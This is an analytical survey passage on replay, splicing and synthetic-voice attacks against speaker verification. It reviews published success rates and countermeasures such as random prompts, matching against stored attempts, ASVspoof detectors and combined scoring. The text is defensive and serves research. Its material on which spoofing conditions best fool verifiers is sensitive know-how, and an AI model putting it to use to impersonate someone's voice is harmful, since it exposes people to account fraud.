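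In *On the Vulnerability of Speaker Verification to Realistic Voice Spoofing*, Kucur Ergünay, Khoury and colleagues varied the playback equipment. Over about two months they recorded 31 men and 13 women in four sessions, which differed in room and level of background noise. They then replayed 50 utterances from each person under four conditions, using phones, a laptop and separate high-quality loudspeakers. They tested two verifiers, one based on i-vectors and the other on a mixture model that compensated for differences between sessions.

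The share of replays accepted ranged from 11.1% to 77.4%. It was between 68.5% and 77.4% with the high-quality loudspeakers, and between 32.2% and 45.3% when the researchers played the same recordings through the laptop's own speakers. Changing only the loudspeaker therefore changed the rate by roughly 29 to 38 percentage points, so a success rate for replay means little without a description of the equipment.

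Replaying the target's own voice through a poor channel sometimes worked less well than having a different woman speak live. The i-vector verifier accepted 17.5% of ordinary female impostors, but only 11.1% and 11.8% of the women's voices replayed on the two phones. A recording of the right voice can fail because the verifier compares the whole sound with its model. Even if the voice's resonances survive playback, enough distortion can outweigh them.

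Even without replay attacks, the verifiers had equal error rates of 4.9% and 6.9% for men, and 10.6% and 17.5% for women, all higher than the 2.98% of the i-vector system in the NIST test. The researchers suggested that their i-vector system might have had too little training data. A weak verifier can accept a replay because it also accepts other speech it should reject, so its acceptance rate for replays is best compared with its own ordinary rate. For men, replaying speech through the high-quality loudspeakers raised the i-vector system's acceptance rate from 6.9% to 77.4%, an increase too large for general weakness to explain. However, the laptop and loudspeaker tests gave the attacker recordings made with the verifier's own microphone, which a real attacker would seldom have.

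### Whether replay was worse than voice conversion and synthesis

Contrary to their hypothesis, Alegre and colleagues concluded that replay posed a greater threat than voice conversion or speech synthesis. Their figures only partly support this conclusion. They tested six verifiers, each with and without normalisation. Replay produced a higher equal error rate than speech synthesis in ten of the twelve comparisons, but a higher rate than voice conversion in only six. The strongest support came from the i-vector system, which had an equal error rate of 30.69% under replay and 19.30% under voice conversion.

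At the ordinary threshold, the systems accepted a larger share of voice conversion attempts than replay attempts in five of the six cases reported. For example, the i-vector system with normalisation accepted 84.67% of voice conversion attempts and 80.86% of replay attempts.

The two measures can disagree because they depend on different parts of the score distribution. Most converted speech scored high enough to pass the old threshold, but it seldom matched the best genuine scores, so raising the threshold could have removed much of it. More of the replays scored as high as live speech, presumably because they contained the real voice, so a higher threshold would have caught a smaller share of them than of the converted speech. Replay was not worse than voice conversion for an operator who didn't know an attack was happening and left the threshold alone.

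Wu and Li found a much clearer advantage for replay over voice conversion. With 20 training utterances, the most they tried, voice conversion passed between 4.68% and 33.23% of the time, depending on the verifier and the target's sex, while replay passed at least 65.28% of the time. With only two training utterances, conversion lowered the false acceptance rate for women on one verifier from 2.39% to 1.06%. Wu and Li thought that badly trained conversion might leave flaws that made the speech less like the target's.

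Kucur Ergünay and colleagues found the opposite order. Through the same high-quality loudspeakers, synthetic speech passed 83.7% to 94.1% of the time, converted speech 73.0% to 89.3%, and replayed speech 68.5% to 77.4%. One possible reason synthetic speech did better than recordings of the real voice is that they built the synthetic voices from each person's first session, which had the most controlled conditions, while most of the replayed speech came from later, less controlled sessions. The synthetic speech may therefore have been cleaner, even if it sounded less human.

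Findings on voice conversion probably conflict in large part because the studies assumed different attackers. Alegre and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of how the verifier extracted its features and used the same features for the conversion, whereas Wu and Li assumed an attacker without that knowledge. The quality of a conversion or synthesis system also depends on who builds it and how much speech they use. Both technologies have improved greatly since 2015, so none of these rankings is a safe guide to artificial speech made today.

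Blomberg's lecture summarises a 2001 student project by Daniel Elenius that tested human impersonation with untrained imitators and one professional. When the imitators practised on a target whose voice already resembled theirs, the false acceptance rate rose from 18% to 48%. For a target of average similarity, it rose from 0% to 17%. The impersonators' success thus depended heavily on existing similarity to the target, which a replay attack does not require because it uses a recording of the target's own voice.

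Alegre and colleagues argued that the danger from an attack depends on how easily people can carry it out as well as on how often it succeeds, so replay could be the greater risk even if voice conversion passed slightly more often. This is a better reason to take replay seriously than its rank in their table. They also thought it natural to assume that replay would be the most common attack in practice. That assumption is reasonable, but none of the early experiments could test it, because the researchers staged the attacks themselves. Researchers can measure how often replays pass in a laboratory, but they would need records from banks and phone companies to find out how often people try them.

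### How far these results apply today

The tests leave little doubt that the verifiers of their time were vulnerable to replay attacks. False acceptance increased greatly in five sets of data, collected or simulated in different ways, and the verifiers included text-dependent and text-independent designs. A flaw in one experiment could not explain all of these results. The tests do not provide a typical success rate, because most of the attackers had excellent recordings and, in the text-dependent tests, also had the right words. All the vulnerability figures given here are for verifiers without a countermeasure, so they would overstate the danger to a system with an effective replay detector.

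There is less evidence on how much the age of the verifiers matters. These experiments used mixture models and i-vectors, which have largely been replaced by neural networks that make far fewer ordinary errors. The i-vector system's results in the NIST test do not suggest that fewer ordinary errors mean fewer accepted replays. Improvements in recognising a voice can just as easily make a verifier more likely to accept a recording of that voice.

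The 2020 experiment by Shim and colleagues suggests that neural speaker verifiers were still vulnerable to replay. Their network's equal error rate under replay was close to what Alegre and colleagues had found for much older designs. But the network made many errors even without replay, so it does not represent the best current verifiers. In the J-SPAW2 recordings of 2026, a replayed voice's chance of being accepted still depended on the replay conditions, as it had with the phones and loudspeakers of 2015.

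By 2020, much of the research had shifted from testing whether replayed recordings fool speaker verification to testing whether a separate detector can catch them. Chettri's (2020) doctoral thesis on replay attacks described them as among the simplest attacks to mount but difficult to detect reliably. An older remedy, which Reynolds and Campbell had already recommended in the 1990s, is to ask for words that the attacker is unlikely to have recorded, so the system does not have to detect the loudspeaker.

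## Asking for new words and remembering old recordings

A system can test whether speech is new by asking for unexpected words, or by keeping recordings of past attempts and checking whether a new attempt is a copy of one. *Playback detection using machine learning with spectrogram features approach* distinguishes this second method from methods that look for features separating played-back speech from live speech.

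### A log-in with number phrases

Random prompts go back at least to 1976, when George Doddington described them in a conference paper. The American company ITT used them in 1989, when it recorded the YOHO collection while testing a prototype verifier for the US Department of Defense. Campbell, Higgins and colleagues write in *YOHO Database* that the prototype stood in the corner of a large, mostly empty room, with a monitor for the prompts and a telephone handset for the replies. Alan Higgins later described a verifier of this kind in an ITT patent, *Speaker verifier using nearest-neighbor distance measure*.

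In Higgins's design, the user types an identity. The system displays three randomly chosen numbers, such as "twenty-six, eighty-one, fifty-seven", and the user reads them into the handset without pausing. A speech recogniser checks the words. If they differ from the prompt, the system rejects the user without examining the voice. If they match, the recogniser marks where each number begins and ends.

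The speaker verifier uses these marks to choose which enrolment frames to compare with each frame of the reply. For example, it compares a frame from a quarter of the way through "twen" only with enrolment frames from about the same point in "twen". The user spoke every number in the vocabulary during enrolment, so the verifier can make these comparisons even if the user has never said these three numbers together. It also compares the reply with speech from 20 other people whose voices resemble the claimed user's. The system accepts the claim if the reply is close enough to the claimed user's speech, relative to theirs.

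A YOHO session used four such phrases and took about 20 seconds, after which the screen showed "ACCEPTED" or "REJECTED". ITT wanted the prototype to refuse no more than 1% of genuine attempts and accept no more than 0.1% of impostors. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *README File for the YOHO Corpus* sets a test ten times stricter on both counts. Neither target covered recordings. Participants could claim to be someone else, but ITT left out the 57 sessions in which someone did this or misread the prompts. YOHO is therefore good evidence of how people answer prompts when they cooperate, but it cannot show how often a replay attack would succeed.

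### Why one recording rarely fits

Higgins's vocabulary contained 56 numbers between 21 and 97. It left out round tens, doubles such as 33, and numbers ending in 8. Any of the 56 could fill each of the three places, which gives

$$56^3 = 175{,}616$$

possible prompts. (The exclusions listed in the patent actually seem to leave 57 numbers, and so 185,193 prompts, but the difference hardly matters here.)

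Suppose an attacker has complete recordings of $n$ different phrases, and the system chooses each prompt independently, with every prompt equally likely. The chance that the attacker has all four phrases needed for a session is

$$\left(\frac{n}{175{,}616}\right)^4.$$

YOHO contains 136 phrases from each speaker. If they were all different, an attacker who had recordings of them all could answer about one random prompt in 1,300. The chance of answering four in a row would be about one in 2.8 trillion.

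The protection depends on the number of possible prompts, however, and some systems choose from a short list. With ten equally likely phrases, a recording of one matches the prompt a tenth of the time. Furui and Matsui (1994), in *Phoneme-level voice individuality used in speaker recognition*, proposed giving the user a new sentence at every use. They modelled each user's phonemes, the basic sounds that make up words, so the prompts did not have to come from a small list of words recorded at enrolment.

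### Checking the words and the voice

A random prompt does little unless the system checks the words of the reply. A text-independent verifier could accept the right voice saying something else, and even text-dependent verifiers do so surprisingly often. Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues measured this in *Utterance Verification for Text-Dependent Speaker Recognition*, using ten known phrases and 30 male speakers. All the speech was live, but they noted that the right person saying the wrong phrase resembles a replay attack. A recording that doesn't match the prompt also has the right voice and the wrong words.

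They combined several voice checkers into one score and several word checkers into another. The results below are percentages.

| Check | Genuine attempts refused | Right speaker, wrong phrase: accepted | Wrong speaker, right phrase: accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Voice only | 0.09 | 10.78 | 4.46 |
| Words only | 23.74 | 0.00 | 73.25 |
| Voice and word scores added | 0.09 | 6.45 | 6.10 |
| Voice and words must each pass | 23.74 | 0.00 | 4.14 |

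Adding the scores lets a good score for the words make up for a poor score for the voice. Acceptance of impostors who said the right phrase rose from 4.46% to 6.10%, and Kinnunen and colleagues warned that an attacker could exploit this weakness. Requiring speakers to pass each check separately removes it, but in this test the system then refused nearly a quarter of genuine attempts.

That refusal rate probably exaggerates how often a word check needs to refuse genuine users. The figures suggest that the researchers set each threshold on separate development data, at the point where the share of genuine attempts refused equalled the share of all other attempts accepted. For the word check, those other attempts included impostors who had said the right phrase, whom it cannot identify. Counting them as its errors made the threshold stricter than necessary. When the word checkers only had to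 tell one phrase from another, their combined equal error rate was as low as 1.43%.

Checking both the speaker and the phrase is still the standard task. *Text-dependent Speaker Verification Challenge 2024* (2025) required entrants to do this using five Persian and five English sentences.

Random prompts also make genuine users harder to recognise, and a better threshold can't remove this problem. People pronounce a word differently depending on the words around it, because the tongue and lips are already moving towards the next sound, an effect called coarticulation. A random prompt puts numbers next to each other that were not adjacent during enrolment, so a genuine user's reply matches less well. Higgins recognised that this would increase false rejections, and he compared individual frames instead of whole words to reduce the problem.

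Another patent, *Fixed text speaker verification method and apparatus*, describes a compromise between fixed and random phrases. The user always says the same identification code and pair of place-related words, which makes the voice comparison more consistent. The system can then ask for five random digits to guard against recordings. If any digit can fill any place, there are 100,000 possible sequences.

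### Joined pieces and copied voices

Higgins thought that an impostor would have "virtually no chance" of having an acceptable answer ready. This is true if the attacker relies on recordings of complete phrases, but the count of 175,616 phrases is misleading if an attacker can join shorter recordings, because the prompts are all built from the same 56 numbers. With usable recordings of a fraction $f$ of these numbers, an attacker could assemble a fraction $f^3$ of the phrases and answer all four prompts in a fraction $f^{12}$ of sessions. That is one session in 4,096 with half the numbers recorded, and 28% of sessions with nine tenths of them.

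These fractions measure only whether the words are available, not whether the verifier would accept them. The joins contain the wrong coarticulation, which should lower the score. But a designer who makes the verifier more tolerant of unfamiliar neighbouring words to help genuine users may also make it more tolerant of joins. Lindberg and Blomberg's verifier accepted most of the joined digits in their 1999 experiment, although they tested only two speakers. Villalba and Lleida later worked on detecting such cut-and-paste speech.

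Speech synthesis is now the more serious problem, because the attacker doesn't need a recording of the prompted words. In their 2014 review, Evans and colleagues describe an experiment from more than a decade earlier. A text-prompted verifier accepted no human impostors and refused 7% of genuine attempts. When researchers attacked it with synthetic speech adapted to the enrolled speakers, it accepted over 70% of the attempts. The experiment involved only 20 speakers, and both the verifier and the synthesiser are long out of date.

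Copying a voice has since become far easier. In his 2025 survey, revised in November 2026, King describes systems that can speak a text in someone's voice, given a small sample of their speech. These systems need no retraining for a new voice and have become the most common approach in published research. King thinks synthetic speech is now natural enough to mislead both listeners and automated systems.

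His survey doesn't measure how often synthetic replies pass a prompted verifier, and the old figure of 70% can't be used to estimate the present rate. But it is hard to see how the prompt itself could stop such an attack. A correct reply used to be fairly good evidence that the enrolled person was speaking at that moment. Now it shows only that a person or program can produce the requested words in a voice the verifier accepts. Prompts are still useful against an attacker who has only recordings, but the system needs another check against one who has a speech synthesiser.

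### Recognising an earlier attempt

Many users would rather say one familiar phrase than read random numbers. Wu and Li considered replay one of the most effective attacks on fixed phrases, though they doubted it would work in a live conversation with a call centre. Storing past attempts can protect a fixed phrase without asking the user to do anything new.

The method works because people never say a phrase in exactly the same way twice, as Zetterholm, Elenius and Blomberg (2005) point out in *A case study of impersonation from a security systems point of view*. A vowel lasts slightly longer, or the pitch falls a little earlier. An attempt that matches an earlier one almost perfectly is therefore suspicious, even though a closer match is better in ordinary verification.

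Shang and Stevenson (2008), in *A playback attack detector for speaker verification systems*, reduced each utterance to a map of its strongest frequencies. In every frame that contained voiced sound, meaning sound made with vibrating vocal folds, they noted the positions of the five highest peaks in the spectrum. Their detector compared the map of a new attempt, $x$, with the map of every stored recording, $x_1$ to $x_K$, and kept the highest similarity score:

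$$s_{\max} = \max_{1 \le k \le K} S(x, x_k).$$

If $s_{\max}$ exceeded a threshold, the detector declared the attempt a playback.

As a simplified example, the similarity score could be the share of peaks that coincide. A new live utterance might share 30% of its peaks with the closest stored attempt, while a replay of that attempt might share 85%. A threshold of 60% would separate them. The replay doesn't reach 100% because noise and echoes hide some peaks and create others. Most of the original peaks stay at the same frequencies, which helps the recording pass the speaker verifier but also makes it recognisable as a copy.

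A growing store increases the risk of false alarms. If a live attempt has a probability $q$ of wrongly matching any one stored recording, and the comparisons are independent, its chance of at least one wrong match among $K$ recordings is

$$1-(1-q)^K.$$

With $q$ at 0.1%, this probability is about 10% after 100 stored attempts and 63% after 1,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because real comparisons all involve the same new utterance and so are not independent. They still show why a threshold that works for a new customer may refuse too many attempts by someone who has been a customer for ten years.

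### The telephone experiments

Telephone banking is a natural but difficult use for this defence, because calls arrive over different networks and handsets, and the detector has to recognise a copy despite the noise and distortion they add. Evans and colleagues reported that comparison with past attempts had lowered the equal error rate in most, but not all, of the telephone experiments they reviewed.

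In 2010 Shang and Stevenson replaced the raw similarity score with a relative one and reduced the detector's equal error rate from 11.94% to 6.81%. Gałka and colleagues, who cite this result in *Playback attack detection for text-dependent speaker verification over telephone channels* (2015), also adjusted their scores but took their matching method from music recognition. Identifying a song from a noisy recording is much the same problem as detecting a copied pass phrase. Their detector looks for pairs of peaks in the spectrogram and compares how the two peaks in each pair lie relative to each other.

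Gałka and colleagues recorded 175 people over the telephone because they could not find a suitable existing collection. They tested the detector on new log-ins and on three kinds of attack using altered copies of old log-ins. The average equal error rate was 1.0%. Any genuine log-ins that the detector wrongly flags add to those that the speaker verifier refuses. The error rate was much lower than the 6.81% of 2010, but the studies used different recordings, so part of the difference may come from the tests.

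Wu, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *A study on replay attack and anti-spoofing for text-dependent speaker verification*, reported an even larger effect with speech from mobile devices. Matching against stored samples cut the acceptance of replays from above 70% to 0.06% for men and zero for women. The starting rates are identical to those that Wu and Li published in 2015, so the two studies probably used the same attacks. If so, 0.06% is about 31 accepted attempts, and since each replay appeared about 29 times, these could have come from only one or two recordings. The replays in the 2015 study were also copies of earlier verification attempts, which are the attacks that stored samples are best at catching.

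Shang and Stevenson's later method, described in *Detection of speech playback attacks using robust harmonic trajectories* (2021), follows the strongest harmonics (multiples of the voice's pitch) as they rise and fall through the utterance, instead of using separate peaks. On telephone channels it gave better protection than other detectors of the same type, and it performed well with one threshold for all users and channels.

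They also examined the different replay conditions in ASVspoof 2017, a public test collection. Their results suggested the method was highly effective against the replays most likely to fool the speaker verifier. This makes sense because a clear copy preserves both the voice characteristics the verifier checks and the details that identify the original recording. A badly distorted copy is harder to match with the original, but the verifier is also more likely to reject it.

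### The cost of keeping users' speech

To recognise copies, the system must keep something from every log-in. Shang and Stevenson's first method needs only the map of peaks, which contains much less information than a recording. But the map still describes how a particular person said a phrase, so storing maps instead of recordings reduces the privacy problem without removing it.

If the system keeps recordings, it creates a collection of the phrases it accepts as proof of identity. Gałka and colleagues include recordings stolen from the server's database among those an impostor might use. The system should recognise a stolen recording played back to it because it has the original, but another company that uses the same phrase has no original to compare. A thief could also use the recordings as samples for speech synthesis, and a customer cannot replace a stolen voice as easily as a password.

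Deleting old attempts limits what a thief can take, but the system can then no longer recognise copies of them. Even research collections of harmless speech raise privacy concerns. YOHO consists of volunteers reading numbers, yet Campbell and Higgins (1994) report in *YOHO Speaker Verification* that the changes made to it before release were mainly to protect the speakers' privacy.

### Recordings that never passed through the system

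The system can recognise a replay only if it has already stored the same utterance. If somebody records the user saying the pass phrase at home, or to another company, the system has no original to compare with the replay. The recording will resemble the stored attempts about as much as a new live utterance does, so it will pass the test. Synthetic speech passes for the same reason. If the system also stores the attack, it should recognise the same recording next time, but the first attempt may already have succeeded.

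The low error rates in the telephone study do not cover this case, because every attack in it was a copy, altered by noise and distortion, of a recording that the person had previously used to log in. The experiments also did not investigate where attackers get their recordings, so they do not show how much a store of old recordings would reduce successful attacks in practice. A replay of an outside recording still passes through a loudspeaker and a second room, so a detector that recognises their effects could catch it without a copy of the original.

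## Detecting the marks of a loudspeaker and a second room

Some countermeasures judge each recording on its own, looking for traces that the extra devices and the second room leave in a replay. Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues point out in *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge*, however, that no method could distinguish the original from an exact digital copy inserted after the microphone. At the other extreme, a replay may contain so much noise and distortion that detecting it is little more than detecting noise.

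### From a recording to a score

A detector first cuts the recording into frames and extracts features, as a verifier does. In the classic design, which Sahidullah and colleagues describe in their review, it then compares the features $X$ with two Gaussian mixture models, one of live speech and one of replayed speech:

$$\Lambda(X) = \log p(X \mid \text{live}) - \log p(X \mid \text{replayed}).$$

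Reynolds's verification score has the same form, but its alternatives are other people. The detector's designer trains both models on labelled examples and chooses a threshold using separate development data. The detector accepts a recording as live if its score reaches the threshold.

The most useful features depend on the attack. For synthetic and converted speech, changes from one frame to the next are especially informative, and some detectors have done better with those changes alone. For replay, the values within each frame are crucial. This makes sense because a loudspeaker alters the spectrum of every frame in much the same way, so a detector that used only differences between frames would miss most of its effect.

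A neural network can replace the two models. It typically takes a spectrogram and learns its own features from the labelled examples. Some designs use the network for the whole decision, while others pass its features to a simpler classifier.

The easiest way to combine a detector with a verifier is to require every attempt to pass both. Suppose the verifier rejects 3% of genuine attempts and accepts 80% of replays, while the detector rejects 5% of live speech and accepts 10% of replays. If their errors are independent, the combined system accepts 8% of replays but rejects almost 8% of genuine attempts. Ordinary impostors are live speakers, so the detector does little to stop them.

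### The first detectors

In *Preventing replay attacks on speaker verification systems*, Villalba and Lleida (2011) built detectors for two kinds of attack on telephone verification. In one, the attacker records the victim from a distance and plays the recording into a handset. They extracted several acoustic features from each call and used them to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin.

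The other attack joins short recordings to make the sentence that a text-dependent system expects. To detect it, Villalba and Lleida aligned the utterance with the user's enrolment speech using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one utterance to fit the timing of another. They then checked how closely the pitch and spectrum of the two matched over time. Unlike the detector for distant recordings, which needs only the new recording, this check also needs the same sentence from enrolment.

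The tests covered 20 speakers and both landline and mobile calls, and error rates stayed below 10% in every condition. Evans and colleagues cautioned that some verifiers might still be vulnerable because those systems compensate for the channel differences that distant recording introduces.

Also in 2011, Wang, Wei and He published a study of channel noise. Live speech should carry the traces of only the verifier's own microphone, so they treated traces of any further device as a sign of replay. According to Evans and colleagues, the unprotected verifier accepted 93% of replays and had an equal error rate of 40% under attack. One countermeasure reduced the equal error rate to 29% and another to 10%, which would still be a serious problem for a bank.

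These teams made their own recordings, so nobody could tell whether one detector was better than another or had only been given an easier test. Kinnunen and colleagues noted that some early studies reported almost perfect detection, but under fairly uniform recording conditions. Other work suggested that accuracy fell when conditions varied.

### The ASVspoof 2017 challenge

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which every team receives the same recordings and the organisers withhold the answers to the test. The 2015 challenge covered synthetic and converted speech, and the 2017 one covered replay.

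The live speech came from RedDots, a collection of short phrases. Volunteers around the world, mostly speaker verification researchers, had recorded them on Android phones. The challenge used ten fixed pass phrases. To make the replays, contributors played digital copies of these recordings through various devices and recorded them again in various places. Four participants in OCTAVE, the EU-funded project behind the RedDots Replayed collection, made 57% of the replays.

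As in several earlier experiments, the attacker did not first have to record the victim from across a room. The organisers wanted to study difficult attacks, which they described as a "stolen voice" scenario.

*ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0*, by Delgado, Todisco and colleagues, breaks down the corrected data as follows. A replay configuration is a combination of playback device, recording device and place.

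| Part | Speakers | Replay configurations | Live utterances | Replayed utterances |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 10 | 3 | 1,507 | 1,507 |
| Development | 8 | 10 | 760 | 950 |
| Test | 24 | 57 | 1,298 | 12,008 |

No speaker appeared in more than one part. The configurations add up to 70, but only 61 were distinct because a few appeared in more than one part. Most of the test configurations were still new to the detectors. The contributors collected the training data at one site, the development data at that site and two others, and the test data at all three plus two new ones. The original paper reported 110 test configurations, but the organisers later merged those that overlapped.

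The replays raised the equal error rate of a verifier without a countermeasure from 1.76%, measured with ordinary impostors, to 31.46%. Earlier experiments had found a similar rise.

Forty-nine teams entered. The organisers' baseline detector had an equal error rate of 24.77%, and only 20 teams did better. The best entry had an error rate of 6.73%, the next best submitted on time had 12.34%, and a late entry had 7.00%. The average was about 26%. The baseline also depended heavily on the variety of its training data, and its error rate was 30.60% without the development recordings.

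In a test of this size, an equal error rate of 6.73% means that the winner refused about 87 live utterances and accepted about 808 replays. In ordinary use, replays are presumably rare. If 100 of every 100,000 log-ins were replays, the detector would catch about 93 of them at the same threshold, but it would also refuse more than 6,700 live attempts.

After the challenge, the organisers sorted the replays into six groups by the scores the better detectors had given them. As expected, the group that was hardest to detect contained the replays that differed least from the original recordings, but the signal-to-noise ratio did not rise steadily from the easiest group to the hardest.

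### Constant-Q features and the winning network

The baseline used constant-Q cepstral coefficients. Ordinary frequency analysis uses the same length of sound for every frequency. A longer stretch separates neighbouring frequencies better but blurs the timing of changes. The constant-Q transform uses long stretches for low frequencies and short ones for high frequencies, so it gives fine frequency detail at the bottom of the spectrum and fine timing at the top.

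The name comes from a ratio that stays the same for every band:

$$Q = \frac{\text{centre frequency}}{\text{width of the band}}.$$

If $Q$ is 100, a band centred on 100 hertz is 1 hertz wide, while one centred on 8,000 hertz is 80 hertz wide. The bands are spaced by equal frequency ratios, like the notes of a piano. The baseline covered nine octaves, from about 15 hertz to 8 kilohertz, with 96 bands in each octave.

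The detector took the logarithm of the energy in these bands and resampled the result at points evenly spaced in hertz. It then applied a discrete cosine transform, which describes the shape of a spectrum with a short list of numbers. The first few describe its broad slope and curvature, and later ones its finer ripples. The detector compared these numbers, and their changes over time, with two mixture models, one of live speech and one of replayed speech.

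The organisers chose this baseline because it had worked best on the synthetic and converted speech of 2015. It may have suited replay less well, because Li, Chen and colleagues found the clearest traces of replay at high frequencies, where the constant-Q transform gives the least frequency detail. Its finer timing at those frequencies might still help.

The winning entry combined three detectors. One was a convolutional neural network, which applies small learned filters across a spectrogram as an image recogniser does across a picture. After each layer, the network kept the larger value from each pair of filter outputs at each point, halving the amount of data passed on. The team trained it to separate live from replayed speech, then fed the features from its last internal layer to a simpler classifier.

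The winning entry used only the official training set, which had three replay configurations, and still had the lowest error on a test with many more. A system with limited training data could therefore still detect some unfamiliar replays. The entry was the best in only one of the six difficulty groups, but it won overall because it did fairly well in all of them.

### A fault in the recordings

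After the challenge, researchers outside the organising team found that some of the original RedDots files contained digital silence, periods in which every sample was exactly zero. When a loudspeaker played such a file in a real room, the new recording contained faint noise in those periods instead. A detector could therefore have recognised some live files by their zeros, without learning anything about loudspeakers or rooms.

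The organisers released a corrected version in February 2018. Delgado and colleagues reported that few files contained the fault and that it had little effect on the baseline, whose equal error rate fell from 24.77% to 23.44%. The rate should have risen if the baseline had been benefiting from the zeros. They warned that the fault might have mattered more for other designs, especially those that learn to focus on particular moments in a recording.

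They also improved the baseline by normalising the features of each recording to the same average and spread. This reduced irrelevant channel differences between the live recordings, which the RedDots volunteers had made on many different phones, though it also removed much of the channel effect that the detector is supposed to find. Together with a measure of how the energy changed through each utterance, normalisation brought the equal error rate down to 12.24%. Without normalisation, adding the energy measure made the detector worse.

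Normalisation also reduced the detector's dependence on familiar conditions. Without it, a mixture-model detector trained on the development data had an equal error rate of 1.36% on the training data, which came from one of the same sites, but 25.33% on the test data. With normalisation these rates were 8.49% and 16.89%. Some of the original detector's accuracy on the training data evidently came from cues specific to the familiar conditions.

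Delgado and colleagues could not fully explain the results, even with full records of the devices and rooms. How well a replay configuration fooled the verifier did not reliably predict how hard its replays were to detect, and two types of detector often struggled with different configurations. Noise and echo seemed to be important clues. The researchers suggested more controlled experiments that would vary one part of the replay chain at a time.

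### Simulated rooms, then real ones

The physical access part of ASVspoof 2019 provided this control through simulation. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes 27 acoustic set-ups that differed in room size, reverberation and the talker's distance from the microphone. In each, the organisers simulated nine kinds of replay by varying the quality of the playback device and the distance at which the attacker had recorded the victim.

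The original speech was recorded in a room with almost no echo. If the organisers had used it unchanged as live speech, a detector could have treated any sign of a room as evidence of replay. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), which describes the data, explains that they therefore passed the live speech through the room simulator too.

The leading detectors did well on the simulated replays, and most beat the baselines by a wide margin. They did substantially worse on real replays from three sites, which the organisers had included but did not count towards the ranking. Nautsch and colleagues thought background noise was the most likely reason, because the simulated rooms had none.

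More recent detectors have low error rates on the simulated data. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 5.09% on the 2019 development set. At the threshold used for the paper's other results, the detector accepted about 3% of replays and rejected about 12% of live utterances. These figures are for simulated rooms, and the results on the real replays of 2019 suggest that the detector may not work as well in someone's home.

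ASVspoof 2021 tested this difference. Teams had to train on the simulated 2019 data, while the test recordings came from nine real rooms, with three microphones and six talker positions in each. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ASVspoof 2021*, concluded that detectors showed some potential for detecting replays in real rooms but generalised poorly from simulated to real acoustics.

Nobody spoke live in the nine rooms used for the 2021 test. The organisers produced the "genuine" attempts by playing existing speech through a high-quality loudspeaker, so a replay differed from genuine speech by an additional recording and playback. A detector that correctly recognised every loudspeaker would have rejected the genuine attempts too. This design made it practical to collect more than 94,000 genuine test recordings under controlled conditions, but the results are only indirect evidence of how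 well detectors distinguish a person from a loudspeaker.

### Scoring the detector and the verifier together

A detector with a low equal error rate is not necessarily the best one for a particular verifier. If the verifier already refuses a poor replay, catching it a second time adds nothing. From 2019, ASVspoof therefore judged detectors mainly by a tandem detection cost, which in normalised form is

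$$\frac{C_0 + C_1 M + C_2 F}{C_0 + \min(C_1, C_2)}.$$

$M$ is the share of live speech that the detector refuses, and $F$ is the share of attacks that it accepts. $C_0$ represents the verifier's own errors, which would remain even with a perfect detector. The weights $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the assumed costs and frequencies of the different attempts, and on how the verifier responds to them. A value of 1 means the detector is no more useful than one that accepts everything or refuses everything.

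This measure assumes that the two components make separate decisions. A system can instead combine their scores, but simply adding them lets one good score make up for a bad one, as it did with voice and word scores. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, discuss a rule that largely avoids this:

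$$s = -\log\left[(1-\rho)\,e^{-v} + \rho\,e^{-d}\right].$$

Here $v$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the recording is if it came from the enrolled speaker than if it came from another live person, and $d$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely it is if it came from the enrolled speaker than if it was spoofed. In the simplest interpretation, $\rho$ is the expected share of attacks among the attempts that the system should refuse.

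Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5, the voice matches well ($v = 6$) and the detector finds strong evidence of an attack ($d = -4$). The average of the two scores is 1, so a system with a threshold of zero would accept the attempt. The formula gives about −3.3, so the system would refuse it. The lower score mostly determines the result because the negative sign in the exponent makes its term much larger.

The formula works properly only if the scores are calibrated, so that a score of 6 from either component represents the same strength of evidence. Sahidullah and colleagues warned that even an almost perfect detector could fail to protect a verifier if its scores were badly calibrated.

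Kurnaz and colleagues trained the final scoring stages of the voice check and the spoofing check together. They left the large networks that extract the embeddings unchanged and adjusted the smaller parts that turn embeddings into scores and combine them. Their training objective was a-DCF, the error measure that also counts accepted attacks. In 2020, Shim and colleagues had instead trained one network for both tasks, which made it worse at each. Keeping the components separate also makes it easier to tell whether a mistake came from the voice check or the spoofing check.

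Combining the scores with a nonlinear rule consistently gave a lower cost than adding them. The best system had an equal error rate of 7.6% in separating genuine attempts from attacks. But Kurnaz and colleagues tested it on ASVspoof 5, a collection built around deepfakes and adversarial attacks. The reasons for combining scores this way apply equally to replay, although a replay detector with less reliable scores might benefit less.

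### When the replayed voice is synthetic

An attacker can also play synthetic speech through a loudspeaker. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects detectors of synthetic speech. They played and re-recorded equal numbers of real and synthetic utterances in six languages, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone.

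All six publicly available detectors made more errors on the re-recorded speech. The researchers then trained the best design on several collections. Its most accurate version had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the re-recordings. Almost all the additional errors were synthetic speech that the detector accepted as real. It classified 97.7% of the real speech correctly, compared with 98.3% before re-recording.

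Noise did not seem to be the main cause, since adding artificial noise to the original files had little effect. Müller and colleagues concluded that playback and re-recording probably remove subtle artefacts that the detector uses to recognise synthetic speech. When they added measured room responses to the training data, the error on the re-recordings fell to 11.0%. These responses came from the same set-ups as the test recordings, so the improvement might be smaller in unfamiliar rooms.

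The labels in this study differ from those in a replay test. A real person's voice played through a loudspeaker counted as genuine, because the task was to detect machine-generated speech. For a bank's verifier, the same recording would be an attack. A deepfake detector that works exactly as intended can therefore be useless against ordinary replay. A replay detector might catch synthetic speech played through a loudspeaker, but this experiment did not test that.

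Müller and colleagues also found that detectors trained on some collections learned a misleading rule. If the fake examples are noisier than the real ones, a detector can learn to treat poor sound quality as a sign of fakery. Detectors with this weakness classified all the re-recorded speech as fake, including the real speech.

### Unfamiliar devices and rooms

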